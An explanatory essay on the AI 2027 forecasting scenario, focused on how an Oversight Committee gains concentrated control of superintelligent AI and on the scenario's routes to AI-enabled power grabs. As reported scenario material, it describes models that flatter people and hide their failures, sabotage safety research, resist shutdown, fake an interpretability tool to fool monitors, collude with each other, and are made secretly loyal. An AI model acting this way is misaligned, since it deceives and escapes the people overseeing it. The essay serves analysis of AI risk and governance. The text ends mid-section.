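# Power concentration in the AI 2027 scenario and its influence on AI safety debate

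## What AI 2027 is and what it forecasts

AI 2027 is a mostly month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published it online on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company that builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Near the end, the story splits into two branches. The AI kills everybody in one, while humans stay in control in the other, though in practice control belongs to a committee of company leaders and government officials whose AI obeys them. People often call the second branch the "good" ending, and it is also why a scenario mostly about runaway AI comes up in arguments about coups.

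Four people wrote the content: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then volunteered to rewrite it, and the four jokingly credit him with the fun parts in AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Lifland described the process in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts, and Alexander reworked several drafts, including the last one. Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

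The method was mostly to keep asking what would happen next. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe in *AI 2027* (2025) how they wrote one period, then the following one, until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and started over, "many times". They also drew on tabletop exercises, role-played simulations in which participants act as companies, governments and AIs. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website puts the number at approximately 25, and adds feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. (The 25 is a rough figure. Elsewhere the group credits "more than a dozen" exercises, and counts over 30 runs of the exercise in all.)

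### The story up to the vote

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain bets heavily on using AI to do AI research. The scenario measures the results with a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5x, meaning OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, each a superhuman programmer, but the multiplier reaches only 4x because experiments still take time and computing power. Each gain then helps produce the next, and the multiplier rises to 10x by June and about 50x in September with Agent-4, or about a year of progress every week.

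The plot also centers on a race with China. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the learned numbers that make up the model, and give them to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By autumn DeepCent is only two months behind its American rival, so every proposal to slow down meets the objection that China could catch up.

OpenBrain trains each of its models on a Spec, a written document that states the goals, rules and chain of command the AI is trained to follow. Agent-1's Spec combines broad aims, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. The engineers can train a model on the Spec but cannot look inside the model to check whether the training worked. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals other than those its developers intended.

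In the story this happens gradually. Training rewards success at hard tasks, but it rewards honesty only where somebody can check, so the models learn to look good. Agent-3 flatters people and hides its failures but does not plot. Agent-4 develops drives that AI 2027 summarises as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown, and it plots to build its successor to serve those drives instead of the Spec.

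OpenBrain finds evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned. Adding random noise to copies of the model makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that it had been subtly sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity, loosely comparable to brain scans, also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team writes a memo, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

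The White House is by now worried about misalignment, the concentration of power in a private company, and ordinary political problems such as job losses. It therefore expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee votes on whether to continue using Agent-4 at nearly full speed or stop and return to an older model. The AI Futures Project notes in its plot summary that the committee members stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

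In the Race ending, development continues, and the government and military come to depend on AIs that are secretly pursuing their own goals. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a sham peace between the two countries. Robot factories multiply, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity with a bioweapon.

In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose written reasoning humans can monitor. These changes let it build a superintelligence that obeys the Oversight Committee. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, so the United States gives it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. The committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world, and rapid growth follows.

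### Why obedient AI is a separate danger

AI 2027's summary labels the last part of the Slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", which makes it hard to read the two endings as simply failure and success. Its list of takeaways also separates two dangers. One is an AI takeover, in which misaligned superintelligent systems develop adversarial goals, disempower humanity, and gain lasting control. The other is that a person or small group with total control over such systems uses them to seize total power. Such rulers could rely on loyal AI and would no longer have to listen to the law, the public, or even their former allies.

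Power concentration means that control over a society's most important decisions passes to a very small group that others cannot check or remove. This can happen through an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize power over a state by illegitimate means, but it can also happen in other ways. In AI 2027, for example, the Oversight Committee begins as part of a government contract, and the officials who set it up are partly trying to stop a private company from becoming too powerful.

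Solving misalignment would not remove the danger of people using AI to seize power. Suppose a city has an AI count its votes, and the AI's Spec tells it to obey the mayor. If the AI is misaligned, it may falsify the count for its own purposes without the mayor knowing. Now suppose engineers fix this completely, but the mayor loses by 400 votes and orders the AI to report a win. The AI complies because it is working as designed, whereas a human clerk might have refused or called a newspaper. Making the AI follow the same Spec more closely would not have prevented this. It would have helped to have a Spec that ranks election law above the mayor, and someone other than the mayor who could verify which version the engineers actually used.

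### A forecast, and what kind

The authors are explicit that the text is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming at predictive accuracy. They repeat the warning at the fork, because the Slowdown ending is the one that readers could mistake for a plan. They do think that slowing down is a better choice than racing. But they reject many of the other choices that people make in both branches, and they left their policy proposals for later work. (The AI Futures Project released another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.)

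The two endings don't have the same standing as predictions. The team wrote the Race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the Slowdown ending by asking what would most likely have to happen, from the same starting point, for humans to remain in control. Rule by the committee is therefore a conditional forecast of roughly who ends up in charge if a few months' delay is enough to solve alignment. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a more robust happy ending, in which alignment takes longer, but couldn't come up with geopolitics they found plausible. Even in the published version, the characters have no good grounds for being confident that their AI is safe, and are lucky that it is.

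Lifland also says that on the large questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, the team tried to write down what they thought most likely. He recalls giving one of the details, the specific goals the AI develops, a probability of something like 10% or 20%, but the team chose those goals anyway because a story needs the AI to have particular ones. The team considers everything through 2026 much better grounded than what follows. They say their guess for how quickly AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to beating all humans at everything could be off by a factor of about five in either direction.

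Many people took the title AI 2027 to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027, and in November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the website to correct this. 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because AI could arrive decades later than expected but only a little earlier, which puts the peak of the distribution before its midpoint. Kokotajlo's median was around 2027 when the writing began but had moved later by publication. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone the story reaches in March 2027, was 2030.

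### How the forecast has held up so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Results on individual predictions were fairly mixed. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

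In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again and revised their forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project now estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures are included. At 75%, the 1.75 years between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become about 2.3, which puts full automation of coding in mid-2027.

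These scores mostly cover technology and money. They hardly test the forecast of who ends up holding power, since the Oversight Committee does not exist in the story until October 2027. The date of one largely political chapter has passed. In that chapter, set in mid-2026, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI research into a single national effort, and the authors graded it as more of a miss. I would therefore give the record less weight in judging the political forecasts.

 

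The forecast dates also changed. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Timelines shortened only slightly more in August.

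In November, four researchers from METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported on 11 weeks they had spent at the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3x to 3x would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

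All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In the scenario, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027 and superintelligence in December, so the authors' forecast has moved most of the way back to the scenario's dates.

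If METR is right, the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of AI 2027's forecast. This is compatible with the August grade, which averaged many measures, whereas the November comparison uses only one. The authors wrote the post in a hurry, warn that it may contain modelling errors, and have not determined why their earlier model did not predict the jump.

The reliability of the new dates depends heavily on the METR estimate, which outsiders can't check. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

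Ramez Naam disagrees more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their work and finds that the length of task it can reliably finish falls far short of the scenario's curve. At OpenAI, the length of task it could finish 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. His data come from different companies than METR's, and he notes that Anthropic has not published anything as detailed, so both findings could be accurate. But his numbers can at least be inspected, and at the bottom of METR's own range, 1.3x, the case for 2027 would be a good deal weaker.

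## How control passes to the Oversight Committee in the text

The Oversight Committee builds up control during 2027, without a coup, through a defense contract, a merger and a set of internal rules. Most of the people who could have objected either know too little to do so or accept a place inside the project.

### The closed group

In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and keep running. The company decides not to release the model, which also suits its plan to use it for research. Only a small group learns what Agent-2 can do. In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland put 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials in this "silo". Of the staff, 140 work on making the AI more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on preparedness for dangerous capabilities and only 10 on alignment. The other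 10 are executives. Of the officials, 15 come from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute.

All of those officials work for the executive branch, so Congress and the courts can learn about Agent-2 only from the company or from people who answer to the President.

In February OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which the AI Futures Project describes as basically the only actor that can still stop the company. A one-line footnote rules out Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too out of the loop. That is little support for an assumption on which much of the later story depends. Judges sometimes block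 federal actions within days, though only when somebody with grounds to sue knows what is happening. The claim that Congress and the courts are out of the loop is also partly circular, because OpenBrain and the White House are keeping them uninformed.

The company has other reasons to court the White House, which can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. When somebody in the administration brings up nationalizing OpenBrain, the President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who tell him it would destroy what makes the company valuable. He adds security requirements to the company's Defense Department contract instead.

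That contract later becomes the committee's legal basis. It dates from late 2026, when the department began buying cyber, data analysis and research work from OpenBrain under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible federal contract exempt from many procurement rules. The authors say they aren't at all confident about this detail and chose it to make the scenario concrete.

Over the next few months the government tightens its control over the company, while few people are informed. After China steals Agent-2, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. In May the contract begins requiring security clearances for everyone working on the models. Some non-Americans and people with suspect political views lose their roles. Employees who sympathise with AI safety also lose theirs, because they might become whistleblowers. By August the government is wiretapping OpenBrain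 employees to protect its secrets.

OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British government learns nothing about models kept inside the company. In July, the trailing American companies push for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because the President already supports OpenBrain.

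### A contract amendment and a close vote

The October leak briefly reverses this. The public hears about Agent-4 for the first time, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, but the subpoenas have no further effect in the story. In the Slowdown ending, the only legislation Congress passes in response provides payments for displaced workers, similar to the COVID payments.

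The White House acts faster. To address its worries about misalignment, OpenBrain's power and job losses, it amends the existing contract to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body in which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. Amending the contract takes only the agreement of the parties, so it requires no congressional vote or public hearing. The White House also considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established much-needed oversight.

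The committee addresses some of these worries better than others. It gives the safety researchers a place to present their case against Agent-4, but it does little about jobs. It also makes OpenBrain's executives share control with the executive branch, which helps if the main fear about a private company's power is that its aims will diverge from the government's. It helps only a little if the fear is that too few people are in charge, because it adds just a few officials, and neither voters nor legislators can overrule the committee.

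When the committee discusses Agent-4, the safety researchers want to stop all internal use of it, while their opponents point to the inconclusive evidence and the race with China. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring that would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the Slowdown ending, and 6–4 to continue in the Race ending. Two members changing their votes would reverse either result, and in the scenario humanity's survival depends on the outcome. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the same leak and backlash precede the vote to continue, so public anger can influence the committee without binding it.

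### How rivals become members

Slowing down gives DeepCent a chance to catch up, because OpenBrain spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September. The White House already has a plan for this, which it considered in August. It would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense, to take the datacenters of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for DeepCent. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that this would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the other CEOs resisted, and suggests that the government could perhaps buy them off by bringing them in.

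In November the President does roughly this. The other CEOs want to preserve their power, and they rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a "soft nationalization" of their companies in return for concessions, including a role in the project. The President then uses the act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The United States has about 70% of the world's computing power, but 20% of the world total stays outside OpenBrain because it is in small clusters, runs critical applications, or is otherwise too hard to gather and secure.

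Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the deal is legally and politically possible because the CEOs cooperate. The CEOs don't sue, and they accept token payments instead of holding out for astronomical ones. In exchange, they and much of their staff move into OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The people with the strongest reason to challenge the merger in court therefore become part of the body it strengthens. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't mention the companies' shareholders, who might well object to selling most of a firm's computing power for a token sum while its chief executive gets a seat on the committee. A shareholder lawsuit looks like one of the likelier ways for this part of the forecast to fail.

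The merger also removes competition as a check by leaving only one project. Until November, a customer or engineer who distrusted OpenBrain could go to another leading American company, and officials could compare what the different firms told them. The Race ending has no such merger, and OpenBrain keeps its lead there by continuing to use Agent-4. In the Slowdown ending, the President puts half the world's AI computing power under one management because of the same decision that gives humans time to solve alignment.

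### Rules that protect the members from each other

The merged leadership consists of CEOs and government officials, with the President overseeing them. AI 2027 describes them as having big egos and many conflicts, and as becoming aware of how much power they hold. The Spec is vague about whose orders the AI should follow, but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A few people begin to fantasize about taking over the world, for instance by giving the AIs secret loyalties.

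An executive and the President could each see his own power grab as a defense against the other's. In one footnote, the executive reasons that any delay gives the President more time to make the AIs personally loyal to him, so it is better to act first. The President reasons that nobody voted for the CEO, and that an executive order would restore democratic authority until someone works out a long-term solution.

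Nobody goes through with it, because some of those in a position to act have scruples and others worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. OpenBrain has also just switched to a model that reasons in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide. The most ambitious members decide to wait for a better opportunity, and the committee writes down some rules. These are in effect a truce among people who don't trust each other, and most of the rules make more sense as protection for the members than for the public.

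The expanded committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President. Mixing the two groups protects the companies and the President from each other. AI 2027 places no legislators, judges or opposition leaders on the committee. It also doesn't explain how members join or leave, so it is unclear whether the old President keeps his seat when a new one takes office at the next inauguration.

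Any change to the Spec needs "sign-off from the full Oversight Committee". This could mean that every member has to agree, which would give each of them a veto. It could also mean that the committee has to decide as a body, so that the CEO or a small subgroup can't change the Spec alone. A majority might then be enough, which would be 8 people on a committee of 15. The only vote with a published count was 6–4, and the committee later votes on questions about the election. But none of those votes clearly changed the Spec, so they don't show which reading is right.

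A veto would protect a minority on the committee from a faction that wanted the AIs for itself. It would help the public less, because it would also protect whatever is already in the Spec, including the committee's own position. If 14 of 15 members wanted to make the AIs answer to Congress, the last member could use the same veto to block the change.

Under the Spec, the AIs also must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. This rule has the most obvious benefit for outsiders, since it guards against an engineer, a security chief or a single executive secretly corrupting the next model. But it doesn't prevent changes that the committee approves.

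Another footnote sets out the order of command. Project leaders' orders override those from other people in the project, and the committee's formally approved orders override those from individual leaders. An executive therefore can't use his rank to turn the AIs against his colleagues if the committee has decided otherwise. AI 2027 puts nothing above the committee. Agent-1's Spec included an instruction not to break the law, but AI 2027 never explains how such an instruction would rank against a formal order from the committee. The vote-counting AI that obeys its mayor has the same gap in its Spec.

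The committee also gives every member access to the logs of all interactions with the models. Members' staff and their AI assistants can see the logs too, which matters because no human could read that much text. (Consumer data is exempt for privacy reasons, and consumers don't have access to the most powerful models yet anyway.) The stated purpose is to stop members from getting superintelligent help in plotting against each other, and the rule seems well designed for that. But it doesn't stop the committee from plotting against everybody else. If all the members wanted to cancel an election, only they and their staff would see the plan in the logs, because no court, reporter or congressional investigator has access.

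One useful side effect of the rule is that a member or aide who objects to a plan can find out about it and leak it. In 2028, even the possibility of a leak makes a difference.

### The 2028 election

By February 2028, Safer-3, a successor to the readable model, is better than top human experts at nearly everything. The CEO checks most of his decisions with it and the President asks it about geopolitics. It says the US can hold back and let China get ahead, race to a decisive advantage, or make a deal with China. Racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear. The President chooses to race after consulting his advisers and the committee, and Congress plays no part in the decision.

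The Vice President is now running for President in a country that mostly wants AI development to stop. He campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. In April, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that it believes is safe.

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the committee has to decide who gets to use it. The members support different candidates, and the open logs prevent anyone from getting advice in secret. Some argue that the sitting government should at least be able to ask it what policies people want, since this would benefit the public too. Others answer that the same argument applies to the other candidates. The committee eventually gives both major parties equal access.

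The AI Futures Project attributes the committee's restraint partly to idealism and partly to the implicit threat of whistleblowing. The members expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if it came out that the committee had decided who won. All three therefore still have some influence without having to act, even though the scenario treats Congress and the courts as too slow and deferential a year earlier.

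The agreement on equal access leaves out smaller parties and independents. The President also has an advantage over the opposition candidate, because he can act on the AI's advice about popular policies, while his opponent, with the same advice, can only talk about them and try to stop him from taking the credit. The committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of his opponent. The election stays mostly fair because enough members vote to keep it that way, and no rule in the text would have stopped them from voting differently.

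During the same weeks, the members discuss with Safer-3 whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally, whether "everyone" includes people outside the United States, and whether there should be safeguards in case the committee itself becomes too hungry for power. They mostly avoid answering these questions because they have more pressing matters to think about, and they leave the committee's rules as they are.

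In May the President announces superhuman AI, and the public gets a smaller version of the new superintelligence, Safer-4, with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. Only a footnote mentions that the public doesn't know about these instructions, and the text doesn't reveal who gave them. They are hard to reconcile with the promise of equal treatment, because AI is the main issue of the campaign and one of the candidates belongs to the administration that built it. Even if both campaigns have the same speechwriter, millions of voters are talking to a product secretly instructed to make them feel better about the incumbent's most unpopular policy.

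In July, a peace treaty with China raises the Vice President's poll numbers further. The treaty the public celebrates is a decoy for a bargain between two AIs. DeepCent-2, the Chinese superintelligence, has secretly admitted to Safer-4 that it is misaligned, and they have agreed that Safer-4's side will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 is also willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent. To enforce the bargain, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, which puts the treaty above any later orders or retraining, and both countries begin replacing their chips with hardware that can run only Consensus-1.

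Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, so at least some people in the American government know the real terms, but voters don't. Once the new chips are in place, future orders can't override the treaty, which two AIs negotiated. This makes it one of the few limits on the committee in the story.

By September, people at town hall meetings are asking the Vice President who controls the AIs. He gives no details, alluding only to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4 and know how to use it. That description is an odd fit for the committee, which is made up of technology executives and government officials, including the President. The Vice President's opponent demands more information and says that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. He replies that Congress would be much too slow. This answer mostly satisfies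 the public, and the Vice President wins easily in November.

AI 2027 attributes his recovery to the treaty, a slower arms buildup and the release of more information. It doesn't claim that the instruction to improve public sentiment changed the result. Still, the voters choose without knowing who controls the AIs, what the treaty really contains, or what OpenBrain has told their chatbots to do. The votes may well be counted honestly, but the election doesn't give the public much control over a body it can't identify.

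### After the election

The following years are very prosperous. Poverty disappears even in developing countries, and many diseases become curable. Inequality rises sharply, but even the richest tycoons rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Most people rely on a superintelligent adviser on their phones, which tries to answer honestly except on certain topics. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations defuses much potential dissent.

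Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. With the help of drones, the protests turn into a bloodless coup that the American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning for years, and democratic elections follow. Similar things happen in other countries. Governments then join a federal world government that carries the United Nations name but is obviously under American control.

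The coup replaces a dictatorship with elections, but it also shows that the AIs can remove the government of a nuclear power without a fight. The text doesn't establish whether the committee ordered the coup or merely allowed it, although the White House had known since 2028 that the bargain did not rule one out. Either way, a technique that works on Beijing would presumably work on a country whose government relies on the same AIs. Because the United States controls the new world government, who controls the AIs in Washington now also matters to people who have no vote there.

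### "So who rules the future?"

In a separate box after the main story, AI 2027 argues that the arrangement of 2028 can't last. The Oversight Committee holds the hard power that year but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. People would eventually realize how much power the committee has and demand that it return this power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to either give up its control or use it to subvert democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members. If it subverted democracy, it could probably stay in power indefinitely.

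The argument assumes that people will find out who runs the country. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this because intelligence will be so cheap that anybody could use AI to investigate. The committee could prevent it by allowing only AIs that conceal the truth, and Kokotajlo and Lifland would count a permanent restriction of this kind as subverting democracy. The story already contains milder versions, such as the adviser that won't answer honestly on certain topics and the hidden instruction in the public model. Neither amounts to a permanent ban on honest AI, but both make it less safe to assume that people will discover the truth by default.

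The committee might give up power if its members disagree. Some of them may want power to be widely shared, and they could go to the press or to Congress if others start plotting. Congress couldn't do much against a united committee with AIs throughout the government, the economy and the military. If the committee were split, AI 2027 argues, the AIs would not work for just one side, and Congress could have real influence. More members might then give way because they wouldn't want to defend the less democratic side in public. Control could pass to Congress, which is large enough that a meaningful number of its members would probably care about people outside it. It might eventually return to the public, especially if some legislators could delay any new power grab until the next election.

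However, some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing power and would challenge democracy if they expected to win. They could overrule or purge the members who object, or offer them concessions. A concession might be a slightly larger share of power, which the recipients could pass on to more people, so some of these deals would be fairly democratic. Other members might hold on to power out of fear. They may have done illegal or unethical things while gaining it, and if power became more widely distributed, somebody with a superintelligent investigator could find out. The AI would also make seizing power remarkably easy. It might identify a nonviolent strategy with almost no risk of failure, and could even keep the elections while steering public opinion toward whatever the committee wanted.

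How much a split among the members would help depends on rules that AI 2027 leaves vague. If formal orders and changes to the Spec require unanimity, one honest member can stop the AIs from serving a faction. If a majority is enough, 8 members out of 15 can give a formal order, and the order of command tells the AIs to obey it over the objections of any individual leader. The other 7 could still leak the plan, but Congress would then face AIs that were all following the majority. The scenario also has no rules on removing members, and even a unanimity rule offers little protection if a faction can first expel whoever disagrees.

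AI 2027 also suggests that the struggle would happen early. Safer-4 could have foreseen all of this, so the committee members most likely fought it out in 2028, and by 2030 they would know whether they had a stable grip on power even if nobody outside could tell. That leaves very little time for the public to find out and object, and public objection was supposed to force the choice. The story never reveals who won. A tiny circle still controls the AIs in 2029, which suggests that the committee had not given up its power by then, though it could have done so later.

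### What the summary leaves out

The project's short plot summary is more definite than the full text. The summary calls the outcome a committee "takeover" and judges the results mostly good, while the full text doesn't use that label and treats both the committee giving up power and its permanent rule as plausible. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a committee can take control, use it fairly well for a couple of years, and still face the decision about whether to give it up. But someone who reads only the summary will think the takeover has happened and turned out well, and won't learn that the full text leaves the outcome unresolved.

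The layout of the full text has a similar effect. The main story ends with rockets launching and the dawn of a new age. In the PDF edition, the AI Futures Project puts the discussion of who rules in Appendix V and the discussion of power grabs in Appendix R, with only a line in the main text pointing to each. Footnotes cover both the secrecy about the public model's instructions and the committee's order of command. Readers who skip the notes and appendices still read about the fantasies of taking over the world and the argument over the election, but then reach a happy ending. People who read different amounts of the scenario could therefore reasonably disagree about what happens, which matters for any claim about what it taught its audience.

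### The committee in the Race ending

In the Race ending, the same committee keeps its formal authority but loses actual control. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that stop the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4. Agent-5 understands what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and grants it more autonomy. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations.

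Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves compare the two endings in a footnote about C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined "conditioners" who could shape all later generations as they pleased. Kokotajlo and Lifland identify the conditioners as the misaligned American and Chinese AIs in the Race ending and as the Oversight Committee in the other ending.

The two branches would also look much the same to an ordinary citizen for a while. AI 2027 describes the boom of 2028 in almost identical sentences in both. AIs in the government manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced by machines, growth soars, and politicians become unusually generous to those who have lost out. Both branches also have a popular peace treaty with China, enforced by an AI named Consensus-1. The prosperity is therefore poor evidence of who is in control or what they intend to do next.

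The outcomes are very different, since the AIs in the Race ending kill nearly everybody in 2030 and the committee does not. The committee is also less united than the AIs. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 strike a bargain against the humans and keep to it, whereas the committee's ten to twenty members have rival ambitions and back different candidates for President, and any member might talk to a reporter. In AI 2027, hope for a return to democracy depends largely on the members falling out with each other.

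## The ways of seizing power that the scenario describes

The committee members write their rules because they fear each other. AI 2027 explains what they have to fear in a box titled "Power grabs" in the November 2027 chapter, which describes two ways to take over a country with AI, by military force or through politics. Either way, the plotter first needs to control the AIs, which he could do secretly or by holding the right job.

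### By force or through politics

In AI 2027, people expect the military to deploy armies of AI-controlled drones and robots soon, because technology is advancing fast and China is racing too. Once those machines are stronger than the human military, power no longer depends on what soldiers are willing to fight for. The AIs in OpenBrain's datacenters, or their direct successors, will design and pilot the machines. If those AIs are loyal to one man, the army will be too, and he won't have to recruit officers who might report him.

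An executive could also take power politically, without violence, starting by replacing his subordinates with AIs loyal to him. Where the law requires a human in the job, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in a footnote, he could appoint the most loyal person he can find and tell them to follow the AI's instructions. A President who did this could have the whole executive branch, not just a loyal cabinet, working on his political agenda. He would also get better advice than any human could give on forming alliances, running campaigns and coming out slightly ahead in every deal. He could keep this advice from his competitors, or let them have an AI adviser that seems helpful but secretly works for him. The country might still hold elections, with the AIs either faking the results or managing public opinion so well that they don't need to. The same political maneuvering could also help prepare a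 military coup.

Faking an election or sabotaging an opponent's adviser is plainly illegitimate, but exclusive access to a brilliant strategist is harder to classify. Incumbents already have more staff and better information than their challengers, and no court would overturn an election because the winner got good advice. The box doesn't define the line between normal politics and a power grab. That omission weakens the political half of the argument, but the ambiguity is also part of the danger, because opponents can't easily rally against a takeover in which each step looks normal.

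The new ruler would be very hard to remove, however he took power. He could use loyal AIs to replace even the people who had helped him, which gives potential accomplices a good reason not to help.

### Getting control of the AIs

A few well-placed people, perhaps an executive and some of the security staff, are enough to give the AIs a secret loyalty. The AIs then serve this group while appearing to serve the company, the government and the customers. The group has those AIs build the next generation with the same loyalty, and repeats this until AIs loyal to it are running everywhere.

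Someone with enough formal authority could begin openly. For example, the President could argue that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to command the military's AIs. This becomes more dangerous if the developers strongly emphasize following orders, rush to deploy the AIs, or train them only half-heartedly to obey the law. Such AIs might refuse only flagrantly illegal orders, so a plotter would need only an excuse that made his order look less blatant.

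AI 2027 also shows how someone could use a formal position to create secretly loyal AIs. Suppose the Spec requires the AIs to follow the CEO's orders, and the CEO orders them to make the next generation wholeheartedly and secretly obedient to him. The current AIs comply because the Spec requires it, so an auditor who compared their behavior with the Spec might find nothing wrong. Once the new generation takes over, it will serve the CEO even if the board fires him and rewrites the Spec.

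The box compares this to a boss who changes the hiring process to favor loyalists, except that AIs could be more loyal than any human. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that it could also be far more secret, because it could all happen on a server with few or no people fully tracking it.

According to the box, the CEO's order would probably be legal, so even AIs trained to follow the law might carry it out. The box gives no legal analysis for this claim, which seems doubtful for a company with government customers. Selling the Pentagon software that secretly answers to somebody else sounds a lot like fraud. However, the AIs might get the order months before any sale, as one training task among thousands, with nothing to mark it as unlawful. The committee's rule against unapproved changes to future AIs' goals covers this case directly, so it is more useful here than a general instruction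 to obey the law.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument relies on three premises that the box doesn't list, and they aren't equally secure.

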